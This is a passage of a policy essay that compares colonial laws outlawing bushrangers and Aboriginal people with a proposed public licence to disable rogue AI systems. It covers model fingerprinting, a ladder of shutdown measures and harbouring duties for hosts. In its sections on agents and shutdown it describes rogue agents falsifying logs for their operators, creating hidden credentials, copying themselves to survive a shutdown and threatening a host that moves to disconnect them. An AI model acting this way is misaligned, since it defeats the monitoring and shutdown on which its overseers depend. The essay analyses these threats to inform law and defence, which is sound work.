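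The original Act was meant to last two years, according to the Legislative Council's *An Act further to continue an Act of the Governor*, passed in April 1834. An 1842 Act extended it to August 1844, and Eburn lists further renewals that kept it in force until the end of 1853, though Foster says it lapsed in 1842. The emergency measure outlasted the transportation of convicts to New South Wales, which stopped in 1840.

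### Proclamations against Aboriginal people

An open licence was unsafe even when it named its targets. On 20 July 1816, during fighting over land west and south-west of Sydney, Governor Lachlan Macquarie proclaimed ten named Aboriginal people outlaws, without a summons or a judge. The proclamation told settlers, convicts and "friendly" Aboriginal people to capture them, and allowed anyone to kill those they could not capture. Macquarie offered ten pounds for each. In November he called off the operations and offered a pardon to any outlaws who surrendered.

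The violence went far beyond the ten people named on the list. In April, soldiers sent by Macquarie had killed at least fourteen Aboriginal people near Appin, including women and children. In May, another of his proclamations had let colonists treat any armed Aboriginal person within a mile of a farm or town as an enemy. A settler who met an armed Aboriginal stranger near his farm in August had little need to check whether the man was one of the ten.

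The government of Western Australia did something similar in May 1833. After Aboriginal men killed two settlers, the brothers Thomas and John Velvick, the acting governor, Frederick Irwin, outlawed three Noongar men and offered rewards for them dead or alive. They included Yagan, a well-known leader, and his father, Midgegooroo. Soldiers captured Midgegooroo and executed him by firing squad within days, without a trial. In July Yagan was out with two teenage brothers he knew and trusted, William and James Keates, when William shot him dead. Yagan's companions speared William to death, but James escaped and collected the reward. An army officer took Yagan's head to England, and Noongar people did not get it back until 1997.

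The Keates brothers knew who Yagan was. They could get close enough to kill him because he thought they were his friends, and the proclamation made betraying him legal and profitable.

The families of people killed by mistake could do little about it. Colonial law did not recognise Aboriginal testimony, as Foster notes, so a settler who killed the wrong man had little to fear if the only witnesses were the dead man's relatives. The lack of recorded errors is therefore almost no evidence that errors were rare. The same would be true of a licence to disable rogue AI systems if most of its victims were abroad, or too small to pay for a lawsuit.

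Colonists also misjudged who was behind an attack. In May 1835 ten Aboriginal men attacked a sheep station at Berrico, in the Hunter region. The shepherds there said nothing about bushrangers, but newspapers soon reported that four bushrangers had led the attack. Foster finds no convincing evidence for this. She thinks colonists preferred the story because they would not believe that Aboriginal people could organise such an attack. The authorities jailed a white man, Harvey Henley, on suspicion, but convicted him only of failing to keep the peace. Later that year the legislature passed a Vagrancy Act that made it an offence for colonists to live or travel with Aboriginal people without a good reason. The newspapers had campaigned for it by citing the supposed bushrangers.

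### Rivals, pretexts and other AI agents

A company that disabled a competitor's AI model could hope to win the competitor's customers, a different incentive from the reward a settler could hope for by shooting an outlaw. A declaration against the whole of GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the July attack, would have let every rival of OpenAI attack a commercial product without breaking the law.

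Keeping rivals out altogether would exclude most of the engineers who understand the most advanced models, because they work for the companies that build them. They are also the obvious people to give a court expert evidence that a model is dangerous. It would be safer to let them advise but require specific permission from the court before they touch a competitor's machines. A judge should also know who employs an expert before relying on the expert's sworn statement.

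Criminals could use the licence as a pretext. An intruder caught inside a company's server could claim to have been hunting the rogue system, and an immunity for reasonable mistakes, which honest engineers need, would make that claim more likely to succeed. A man who shot his neighbour in 1865 and claimed to be hunting the outlaw John Gilbert would have had to explain the mistake, because the body could be identified. An intruder on a server may leave no evidence to examine, especially after deleting the logs. Disabling a model also takes much the same access as stealing it, since anyone who can delete the weights can usually copy them first.

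An attacker might not even have to break the law openly. If a company planted part of the rogue system's code on a competitor's machine and tipped off the public, strangers acting in good faith would disable the machine.

The law could make these abuses harder. It could require anyone planning to act to first send a short notice to an official register, giving the machine's address, the evidence and the planned step. This should take a couple of minutes, and it would stop people from inventing their reasons afterwards. The immunity should never cover copying data. Anyone who claims the immunity should have to prove that they had reasonable grounds, whereas the Bushranging Act put the burden of proof on the person seized, who also risked triple costs for complaining.

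"Anyone" might also include AI agents. An agent cannot be prosecuted, so only the person who sends it needs immunity. There is a good case for protecting that person, because agents like those in the July attack act so quickly that a defender who had to type every command would usually be too slow.

But with agents, N would no longer be the number of people who had decided to act. One person could start 10,000 agents in an evening, and at the illustrative error rate that single decision would lead to ten wrongful acts. The errors would also be correlated, because copies of the same model tend to share weaknesses. A false trace that misled one copy would probably mislead most of them, and they might all attack the same innocent server.

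The July agents were also poor at respecting limits. A public notice allowing anyone to attack a certain system would give agents like these a much better justification than they had in July. Two groups of defending agents might even mistake each other for the target, and each could plausibly claim to be acting under the licence.

The colonial legislature had a similar difficulty with convicts. Even after it limited the power of arrest to free people and the police, convicts went on arresting free men, because most constables were convicts. A law that licensed only human beings would achieve just as little if they could hand the whole job to agents. It would do better to make one named person responsible for each group of agents, and to require that person to approve every machine before the agents touch it. This would slow the agents down, since a careful person might approve only a few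 dozen machines an hour.

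## Finding and stopping a target that has no single body

Before anyone can approve a machine as a target, they need a way to tell that the declared system is running on it. Identifying a bushranger was fairly easy. Chief Justice Stawell could describe two men whose names he did not know, and the magistrate after Glenrowan could look at a corpse and record that it was Joe Byrne. Identification still failed sometimes. The fire that police lit at Glenrowan badly burned the bodies of Dan Kelly and Steve Hart, and stories that they had escaped circulated for decades. But each outlaw had only one body to find, whereas an AI system may be running as many copies on different machines.

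AI systems "lack bodies", as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) put it in *How to Count AIs*. A single conversation with a model can move between many chips in data centres on different continents. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later FBI agents arrive because at least one of these programs has been using a defence contractor's network. By then several of the programs no longer exist, and nobody recognises the program that approved the connection.

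Arbel and colleagues want to know how many AI agents there were because a penalty cannot deter an agent if it falls on a different one. For a law that only disables, it is enough to identify what has to stop running for the harm to stop, which is easier. This will differ from case to case, and a declaration has to describe it in words that strangers can apply.

### What a declaration could name

A court could name the system's file of weights as the target. The usual way to identify a file exactly is by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a common hash formula, the chance that two different files share a code is about one in 10^77, so an engineer who found a match could be sure she had the right file. But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code. Companies routinely compress models to run them on cheaper machines,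 which alters most of the numbers but leaves the model working much as before. A declaration that identified the model only by its hash would therefore not cover a compressed copy.

A hash is also useless to somebody who cannot read the file, and the university engineer in the earlier example cut the server off from outside, without access to its files. The server may not have held any weights either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, separates the model, which only produces output, from the program that turns the output into action. The two ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms, so the engineer's server might have held only the program, which sent its requests to a model in a data centre elsewhere.

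Naming a running instance by its network address would be precise, but the address could be out of date within hours. A declaration could instead name the agent together with its accounts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a scheme that records a hash of an agent's model and gives the agent its own secret digital key. Copying the model does not copy the key, so a declaration that named the key would not affect other customers' copies. This would work only as long as the rogue agent kept using its own key, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used other people's credentials.

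The broadest target is a whole service, which is easy to find, but disabling it also cuts off everyone who uses it lawfully. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew both models from everybody. It finished restoring access on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. That order went to the company that ran the service, whereas an open licence that described its target as broadly would have invited strangers to attack it.

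Naming a model is worse still if its developer has published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an update to GPT-4o turned out badly in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, because nobody has a reliable way to stop existing copies. Hugging Face's staff used an openly available Chinese model to analyse the July attack. If the attackers had been running the same model, a declaration against it would have made the defenders' copy a lawful target too.

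### Fingerprints

Researchers have looked for ways to identify a model that are broader than matching one exact file but narrower than matching a whole family of models. Such a "fingerprint" is a measurement that stays roughly the same when somebody alters the model. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives a model 250 fixed questions and records the words that rank highest late in its internal processing. To compare two models, it divides the number of words their lists share by the number of distinct words across both, giving a score between 0 and 1.

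Heavily compressed copies scored between 0.82 and 0.85 for similarity to their originals, while the most similar pair of different models scored 0.81. A court could set a threshold between those figures, but the margin for error would be about 0.01. Copies are harder to identify after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job. Models fine-tuned from the same base scored only 0.39, while models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 (0.33 and 0.35 after correcting for vocabulary). A threshold low enough to catch fine-tuned versions would therefore also catch models with no common ancestor. The method is better for finding leads. For five models derived from known originals, the right original was always among its top two candidates.

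Other fingerprints are less affected by fine-tuning. One in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) gave similarity scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned version in its tests, while scores from methods that compare the weights directly dropped sharply for some. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern behind a model's refusals of harmful requests. This pattern survives compression and fine-tuning but is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training, and a rogue system is more likely than most to have such damage.

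Better fingerprints would not solve the legal problem, because they show which model a file derives from, not what the model has done. If a rogue agent runs on a fine-tuned version of a popular model, even a perfect fingerprint would also match every honest customer's version. The fingerprint would be good evidence for a court that already had a suspect file and time to examine it.

A description of what the target is doing and where would help strangers more. It would resemble the technical traces included in a notice to an unknown owner. A judge could list the addresses the target is attacking from, the stolen credentials it is using and, if anyone has one, a hash. The court might have to revise the list every few hours.

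### A substitute for "armed"

The 1865 Act's "armed" condition was easy to apply because an untrained settler could recognise a gun from a distance. AI agents have no comparable visible sign. Josh Gottheimer, a congressman promoting a bill called the Stop Rogue AI Act, complained that agents are "running loose in our networks, and nobody can see them" (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*).

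Nearly every server meets the condition considered earlier, that the system is running and connected to a network. An attack in progress would be a better substitute. The engineer would need records from her own network showing that the machine had attacked it within, say, the past hour, in the way the declaration describes. She could check these records quickly and keep them as proof.

The test would miss a system that was inactive or copying itself without attacking anyone. That seems acceptable, since a court has more time to deal with a system that isn't attacking. Hijacked computers are a harder problem. An attack often passes through a machine whose owner knows nothing about it, so the engineer's records show the last machine on the route, which may belong to a dentist's office. An attack in progress can justify blocking the machine it comes from, but it isn't enough evidence to justify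 deleting the machine's contents.

### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

If the declaration is sound and somebody has found the machine, there are several possible responses. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on the powers of US authorities, puts them in order, with cutting electrical power last because it is the most costly and least precise. The first three columns of the table follow the paper, and the last two are inferences about bystanders and strangers.

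| Step | Who can act | Why it may fail | What else stops | Could a stranger do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, operator | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully | Nothing | Partly, by reporting an attack |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection, cancelling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about | Other work that uses the same accounts | Only on their own systems |
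| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers outside the developer's control | Possibly every customer's use of the model | No |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised | Other tenants' computers | Only by breaking in |
| 5. Compulsory network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | One missed connection is enough to defeat it | Everybody who depends on the same links | Only by sabotage |
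| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad | The whole building, perhaps its neighbours | Only by sabotage |

Cutting the power is the most popular answer to a rogue AI system and among the least dependable. On two recent occasions, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that this might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that can move faster than anyone can detect them and issue an order. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identified hardware. That hardware may be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing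 power than training it and could be done at many small sites.

Colgan and colleagues also warn against treating the failures as independent accidents. A power cut is worth considering if the developer is unwilling to act, is unable to act, or has lost control of its own monitoring, or if nobody can agree that control is gone. If each failure independently had a one in ten chance of happening, all four would coincide once in 10,000 cases. But a capable system might cause several at once by deceiving its operators and falsifying their records.

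### A fine-tuned agent on leased servers

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses the unpublished weights of an advanced model and fine-tunes them for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre shared by many companies. Over several weeks the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees.

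Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs. Cancelling its credentials fails because it has created new ones under the firm's genuine billing account, and nobody has a full list of them. The developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned version or the machines.

That leaves the data centre's operator, which could switch off the rented machines if persuaded or ordered to. But to the operator, the firm is a verified customer with a paid account. If the operator refused, the authorities could try to cut the building's network links, but they would have to find all of them. Cutting the grid connection would affect every other tenant, and the agent might well keep running on backup power.

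A colonial-style declaration that named the hash of the developer's model would miss the agent, because fine-tuning changed the file, and would expose the developer's other licensees to attack. The firm could supply the hash of its own version if it still trusted its records. The most useful identifier would be a location, such as the machines that the firm rents in a particular building. A location is the closest thing to a body that an AI system is likely to have, but it would identify the agent only while the agent stayed there.

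Once a court knows the location, however, it hardly needs the public. The operator's staff can disconnect the right machine, which is much safer for the neighbours than a stranger breaking in over the internet. If nobody knows the location, 10,000 licence holders cannot disable anything. The few hundred victims could still help to find it, because each holds part of the trail, but they need no immunity to read their own logs. The licence to disable matters only when a stranger has found the machine and nobody with control over it will answer or obey, as in the university engineer's case at two in the morning.

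Copies weaken the case further. The earlier calculation about crowds assumed a target that needed stopping only once. Suppose there are k copies and the public has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all of them is 0.99^k, which is about 61% for 50 copies and less than 1% for 500. Stopping most of them would still reduce the damage, at least for a while. But if one remaining copy can restart the others, the public could disable 499 machines, some by mistake, without ending the emergency.

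### Narrow and broad measures

Later steps on the ladder do not always do more collateral damage than earlier ones, although their order gives that impression. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible shutdowns at several levels of the technology, from chips and buildings to networks and software, and finds both narrow and broad options at every level. At the network level, a company can block a single address or cut the links between many. At the hardware level, it can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

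Disconnecting one chip may therefore disturb fewer people than cancelling an account on which a hospital's booking system also depends. A declaration should limit what people may do according to the harm it would cause others, whichever level they act on. CSET also distinguishes whoever can carry out a shutdown from whoever owns the technology. In the Brown example, the data centre's operator owns neither the model nor the agent, but it can stop both.

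The right measure also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block an address or cut off an account. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, which somebody has to coordinate. Feldgoise and colleagues would want whoever orders a shutdown to know first where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

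A stranger would struggle most with the last of these. The inquest jury at Singleton had Joe Governor's body as evidence. An engineer who cuts off a server sees the attack stop, but she would see the same thing if the agent had paused or moved. Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent, including its tools, the servers for its program and its model, and the power supply, and finds that none is sufficient alone. The program can start again elsewhere if somebody shuts down its server, and instructions the model has already issued may still go through after somebody stops it. No measure recalls a message or payment the agent has already sent.

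The July incident revealed a seventh place, the package store that the agents used as a message board, though losing their first board had delayed them by only a few days.

Developers are trying to make their own shutdowns faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These could act much faster than a court or a volunteer, but only on computers and accounts that OpenAI controls.

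### What the public can reach

Perez discusses the red stop button on an escalator, a modern open licence that works reasonably well. Anybody may press it in an emergency. The danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognise, and stopping the machine is normally safe. None of these conditions holds for an AI agent on a distant server.

Even a stop button depends on people knowing about it. In February 2026 an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, caught Steven McCluskey by his clothing. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but they fit the colonial experience, in which permission alone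 led few people to act.

Most people can take the first two steps of the ladder on their own equipment. They can report an attack, change passwords, block an address and unplug a device at home that an agent has taken over. None of this requires a declaration, but a declaration could tell people to do it and explain how. Perez would also fit physical equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, with a clearly marked manual control that anyone in the room can use without a password. This would give the public the power to stop a machine, but only the one in front of them.

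A stranger could also tell an agent to stop. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent shut itself down on his instructions, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A thief could take over such an agent as easily as a bystander could stop it.

### Suspending and deleting

The owner of a system suspended by mistake can restart it, much as Anthropic restored its two models. If someone has deleted the weights, the owner has to restore them from a backup or train the model again.

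The argument for deletion is that a suspended system might come back. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat. A contained system may survive, and if people lift the containment too early, they face the same threat again. A hostile system may also have left dormant copies on other devices.

This is a good reason for the authorities to finish the job, but it does not justify letting strangers delete files. Deleting one copy does not remove the threat if others exist, and if none do, the suspended file can do no harm while a court decides what to do with it. Deletion also destroys evidence, including logs that might show where other copies went and the file itself, which could be compared with them. Perez points out that even cutting the power can corrupt such logs. The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress would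 require a company to preserve a system's weights and records after an ordered shutdown, and a public licence should require the same.

Suspending software can permanently harm the people who rely on it, even if the software itself can be restarted. Restoring a clinic's server after six hours offline would not undo the harm to a patient who received the wrong drug in that time. Perez compares some shutdowns to those of a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can release the gas that the operators meant to contain. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent has diverted power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water, and the plants take days to come back after the agent is stopped. A stranger usually cannot tell from outside whether a server controls a website or a pump. The licence should therefore exclude machines that run physical processes, unless the plant's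 own staff agree.

A suspension also has to last. The settlers who caught Jimmy Governor could hand him to the police, but an engineer who cuts off a distant server has nothing to hand over and cannot guard the machine. Anyone who controls it can reconnect it a minute later, including the person who was letting the system run there.

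## Harbourers, kin and owners

A disabled AI system stays disabled only if nobody around it restarts it. The legislators of 1865 had a similar problem with the people who fed and hid bushrangers, and they devoted four of the Act's ten sections to cutting outlaws off from their friends and money.

### Fifteen years for a meal

Section 4 of the New South Wales Act made it a felony to "voluntarily and knowingly" harbour a proclaimed outlaw or give him "any aid shelter or sustenance". The section also covered supplying him with guns or riding gear, warning him to help him escape, and withholding information from officers searching for him. An offender forfeited all his land and goods and could be imprisoned for up to fifteen years. There was no exception for relatives, so a mother who fed her outlawed son could lose the family farm. Victoria kept the fifteen-year maximum but, according to the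 text on KellyGang, left out the forfeiture.

Bushrangers often demanded meals at gunpoint. The Act allowed a defence of compulsion, but only to a person who went to a magistrate or the police "as soon as possible afterwards", told them everything and swore to it. This excused families who had acted out of fear and gave the police recent information. But Dan Morgan had burned down Vincent's woolshed because Vincent talked to the police. White reports that, while Vincent was strapped to the fence, Morgan denied that anyone harboured him, saying "I force my company upon them". White could not find out whether the government ever compensated Vincent. A family that reported a visit, as the Act required, risked the same retaliation, and the Act offered them neither protection nor money.

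Section 5 made harbouring easy to charge, because the prosecution could repeat the words of section 4 without specifying what help the accused had given the outlaw, such as a horse or a loaf of bread.

Under section 6, a magistrate or police officer who reasonably suspected that an outlaw was in a house could demand entry at any hour, and break in if refused. He could then seize all the guns and arrest anyone he reasonably believed had helped the outlaw. He needed no warrant. This power began with the summons, before a judge had outlawed anyone, whereas the harbouring offence began only with the proclamation.

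Under section 9, if an outlaw was later convicted, anything he had sold or given away since the warrant for his arrest became his again. He therefore could not keep his farm from the Crown by signing it over to his brother. The section made no exception for honest buyers. Because it required a conviction, it could not undo any sale by John Gilbert, who died before he could be tried.

### The Clarkes' district

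The outlaw Thomas Clarke came from a large family in the hills around Braidwood, in the south of New South Wales. Braidwood Times' *A downward spiral* attributes local people's reluctance to inform on him to these family ties. By April 1867 most of his male relatives were dead, in prison or awaiting trial. A newspaper list reprinted in Tobin Family History's *Bushrangers* (2013) records one uncle awaiting trial for harbouring, another in prison for ten years, a third in prison for life and a fourth, the outlaw Patrick Connell, dead. Clarke's father had died in gaol while awaiting trial for murder, and one of his brothers was serving ten years.

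Even so, Thomas Clarke and his brother John spent the night before their capture in a hut with their cousin Thomas Berry, who had married two months earlier. Berry and his wife were looking after three of her younger siblings, aged five to eleven. When the police opened fire in the morning, the couple ran out with the children, and the police arrested Berry.

Some months earlier, the government had sent a prison warder, John Carroll, to the district with three other men. Carroll tried bribes and arrested Clarke's two sisters and several other relatives and friends for harbouring. People accused him of treating the sisters roughly. In January 1867 all four men were murdered about two miles from the hut of a settler named Daniel Guinea. There is no proof that the arrests provoked the murders.

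Guinea swore that he had seen Thomas Clarke on the road around Christmas. He had also heard galloping near his hut on the night of the murders, but said "I saw no one". The answer was prudent, whether or not it was true. The Act seems to have let a man who saw an outlaw keep quiet about it until an officer searching for the outlaw asked him. After that, he could be imprisoned for fifteen years for staying silent.

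Fear of being charged may also have led people to report crimes that had not happened. According to Araluen Valley History, a man who had lent Patrick Connell a horse had to report it stolen so that the police would not charge him with helping Connell. The same account suggests that another man, James Hyland, reported a friendly chat with the gang as a robbery for the same reason. Its author sympathises with the gang and has a motive for explaining robberies away, but the police's own gazette called Hyland's report "a doubtful case".

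Enforcement also depended on magistrates who lived among the bushrangers' friends. White describes a huge protest meeting at Araluen after a magistrate gave bail to Clarke's uncle Michael Connell, whom the police suspected of involvement in the murders. People accused the magistrates of favouring the gang's friends to protect their own property. A commission of inquiry heard from about forty witnesses, and the government then dismissed one magistrate. The police eventually tracked the Clarkes' horses through wet ground, and a civilian informer received £500 of the £1,500 reward.

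### Twenty men at Beechworth

Victoria tried mass arrests of the Kelly gang's sympathisers. Public Record Office Victoria describes their network as a "bush telegraph" that kept the gang ahead of the police. After the Euroa bank robbery in December 1878, the head of the police, Frederick Standish, called in the officers who knew the district and asked them for names, which Superintendent Hare wrote down. The police then made the arrests without first trying to collect evidence, according to the Royal Commission that examined the affair in 1881. Local people approved at first. The Argus reported that they believed the police had "taken the proper steps at last".

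KellyGang records that twenty men appeared in court at Beechworth on 18 January 1879, charged with passing information to the gang. The prosecutor dropped the charges against six. The evidence the Argus reported against some of the others was thin. Superintendent Sadleir said he could name a score of witnesses against an uncle of the Kellys, but could bring none of them to court. Some were constables out chasing the gang, and the rest were members of the public who, he said, feared the outlaws more than they feared the Act. He also admitted that the uncle's offence dated from before the proclamation on 15 November. The harbouring section applied only to help given after the proclamation, so on Sadleir's own evidence the man had not broken it, but the magistrate sent him back to gaol for eight days.

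The police had slightly more evidence against Francis Hearty. A constable had shown him a printed warning, and Hearty had replied that he would give the Kellys "tea and tucker whenever I like". But he never said he had done so. He had also refused to give the police any information, which was an offence only if he knew something relevant.

For weeks the police kept asking for more time. Hare complained in his evidence, on KellyGang, that he had to go to Beechworth on five, six or seven Fridays to fight for it. In late January the Ovens and Murray Advertiser, which wanted the Act enforced in full, pointed out that the police still had nothing but suspicion. At a hearing on 25 February, reported in KellyGang's *Beechworth Police Court*, the police asked the court to release Thomas Lloyd, and his lawyer called it "a grand end to a grand fiasco". A week later John Hart went free and seven others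 went back to gaol, according to The Argus' *The Kelly Sympathisers*. The last of the men got out on 22 April, after nearly sixteen weeks, and the court had convicted none of the twenty.

The Royal Commission thought the arrests had done real damage by offending people's sense of liberty, alienating some who might have helped, and taking officers away from the search. They also failed to cut off the gang's supplies. On 10 February the Kellys robbed the bank at Jerilderie while at least twelve of their supposed helpers were locked up.

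This is weaker evidence against harbouring laws in general than it looks, because the police, the commission found, had left some of the gang's known close associates free. In 1865, by contrast, the police knew which house Gilbert and Dunn were likely to visit, and fear of the penalty may have helped persuade Dunn's grandfather to give them up. The threat probably worked best on a particular person who had good reason to think the police could prove a case against him.

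### What relatives did for an outlaw

An outlaw's relatives helped him in several ways, and people who were not related to him could have given some of that help. This weakens one objection to comparing outlaws with AI systems, which is that an AI system has no family for a government to threaten.

An outlaw's relatives sheltered him, as Berry did, and kept watch. Hare and a party of police hid in the hills for 25 days, watching the hut of Joe Byrne's mother at night, until she found their camp. Relatives could also betray him, since they knew where he slept.

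Patrick Connell's kin and neighbours mourned him. A witness wrote to Clarke's sister that there was not a dry eye in the crowd when the police brought Connell's body into Braidwood. The constable who shot him applied for a gold medal eleven years later, but the police refused to recommend it.

Some relatives spoke up for the outlaw or refused to be ashamed of him. In April 1867 Clarke's sister Annie visited Goulburn and changed her dress at least four times in one day. White quotes a newspaper writer who thought this did "more harm than fifty revolvers".

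Relatives could also cause trouble for the government after a death. After the siege at Glenrowan, Sadleir let the families have the burned bodies of Dan Kelly and Steve Hart. He told the Royal Commission that he then asked Standish, his superior, to leave the matter alone. A cable in Papers Past's *The Kelly Gang* reported that Hart's brother had fifty armed men ready to resist an inquest. The Commission also heard that a police sergeant later thought the sympathisers would rise only if the police tried to arrest one of them. More than 30,000 people reportedly signed a petition to spare Ned Kelly. The government still hanged him, but the police had learned to be careful around his family.

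This protection depended on whether anyone in power feared the relatives or was willing to listen to them. Joe Governor's family had no such influence, and the people of Singleton treated his corpse as a joke.

An AI system has no relatives, but other people can fill most of the roles that an outlaw's relatives did. Its hosts give it shelter, and its owner, who knows more about it than anyone else, can inform on it. Some of its users may mourn it. It can also plead its own case. Eburn notes that Ned Kelly did so in a long letter written around the time of the Jerilderie robbery. Kelly had trouble getting his letter published, but an AI system with internet access could write to thousands of people in an afternoon.

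### The host who does not know

John Dunn spent months breaking horses in the far north-west of New South Wales while he was an outlaw. The man who hired him committed no felony if he did not know who Dunn was, because section 4 applied only to people who acted "knowingly". Most companies that host a rogue AI system would be in the employer's position. A host rents machines to thousands of customers, and privacy rules or encryption often prevent it from seeing what they run.

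A legislature could require hosts to look, but existing internet law mostly avoids this. American law requires online services to report child abuse images they know about, but not to search for them. The European Union's Digital Services Act generally protects hosts from liability for illegal material they don't know about, and rules out any general duty to monitor customers. It also requires hosts to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This is close to the colonial rule against withholding information, except that hosts must report without waiting for the police to ask.

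A harbouring law for AI could use the same approach. Liability should begin when the authorities send the host a notice with an address, an account or some other trace to look for, much as the constable showed Hearty a printed warning. A published declaration should not be enough, because a host cannot tell from a model's name which of its machines is running it. After receiving the notice, the host would have a few hours to search its records, disconnect what it found and reply. If it deliberately left such notices unopened, a court should treat it as if it had read them.

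OpenAI's response in July 2026 shows why the duty to search matters. Four days after ending all use of the main model, the company found one more version running. A law that punished only knowing harbourers would not have covered those four days, because the company did not know about that version. If the law had punished every host regardless of knowledge, the company would have been guilty even if it had searched as well as anyone could. Under a duty to make a reasonable search, the more useful question of how the company missed that version would have been relevant.

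The Act's rule on compulsion would suit a hosting company well. Suppose an agent has copied the company's customer files and threatens to publish them if the company disconnects it. The company should be excused for keeping the agent running for an hour while it decides what to do, provided it reports the threat at once, preferably by telephone, since the agent may be reading its email. If the agent carries out its threat because the company reported it, the law should also give the company compensation, which Vincent may never have received.

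The colonial power of forced entry would need much tighter limits if it were applied to rogue AI, because seizing every machine in a data centre could shut down hundreds of businesses, whereas the search of Berry's hut disturbed one household. A judge can approve a search warrant by telephone, so there is little reason to let police break in on their own suspicion. The warrant should cover only the machines that evidence links to the rogue system.

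### The owner, the customers and other agents

An owner has less excuse than a host, because it usually knows what its model can do and can afford to look for missing copies. After a declaration, it should be an offence for the owner to keep paying for the system's computers, restore the system from a backup or help it avoid a search. Storing a copy that nobody runs should not be an offence, since the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights.

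A company that has lost control of a model may keep quiet because an admission could bring lawsuits. Under Section 4, a settler who had fed an outlaw under threat could clear himself by giving the police a full and prompt account. A similar rule could let an owner escape a harbouring charge by immediately reporting everything it knew, although the people its model had harmed could still sue.

The rule against transferring property would be useful against an owner who sent the weights to a sister company abroad after receiving a court's notice. Cancelling the transfer would not bring the file back, but it would stop the sister company from claiming to be an innocent new owner. Applying the rule to money the agent itself had spent would be less fair. If an agent rented a server with stolen funds, the host might have to repay the money even though it had supplied the service in good faith, just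 as an honest buyer of an outlaw's horse would have had to give up the horse.

Customers' ordinary use of an AI system should not count as harbouring unless they are running the system or giving it access to other machines. A hospital's monthly subscription helps to keep a model running, and "any aid shelter or sustenance" is broad enough to cover the fee. But the hospital's doctors may need a few days to switch to something else, and their use does little for a rogue copy on a distant server.

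Some users would resist the disabling of an AI system out of affection for it, and they are the closest thing it has to relatives. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days because so many users protested, and withdrew it for good in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired.

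Users like these can do no more than protest if the company holds the weights, but if the weights are public, they can keep a model running at home. The police would then, much like Hare, have a long list of suspects, little evidence and a good chance of creating sympathy for the target by making arrests. A prosecutor should have to prove that a user went on running the declared system after a personal warning. Even then, it would probably be better to ask the user to switch it off first.

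Other AI agents can also help a rogue one, as hundreds did in July by joining the attack on Hugging Face. In such cases the duty has to fall on whoever runs the helping agent. A company whose agent shares its password with a rogue system has not knowingly harboured anything, but once it receives a notice, it should have to check its agents' records and cut off their access.

### Who would object to a deletion

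If a stranger deletes a rogue AI system, the law treats this as damage to the owner's property. The owner can complain, but after a public scandal the owner may be more eager than anyone to get rid of the system and the records of what went wrong. Users might object, but a court would not normally have to hear them. Very little therefore prevents an unnecessary deletion.

This matters more if the system has interests of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that this is a realistic possibility for some AI systems in the near future. Some leading scientific theories explain consciousness by the way a brain shares and uses information, which a computer might also do. Some philosophers think a being that sets and pursues its own goals could matter morally even without feelings. Long, Sebo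 and colleagues did not claim that any existing system was conscious, but they argued that companies should prepare because nobody can rule it out.

Others think AI systems have no interests. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and in particular on having a body that must keep itself going. If he is right, a program would not be conscious however well it imitated a person. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, warned in 2025 that people would start campaigning for the rights of systems that merely seem conscious. A model's plea for its life would not settle whether it is conscious, because models learn to write from human text, which contains many such pleas.

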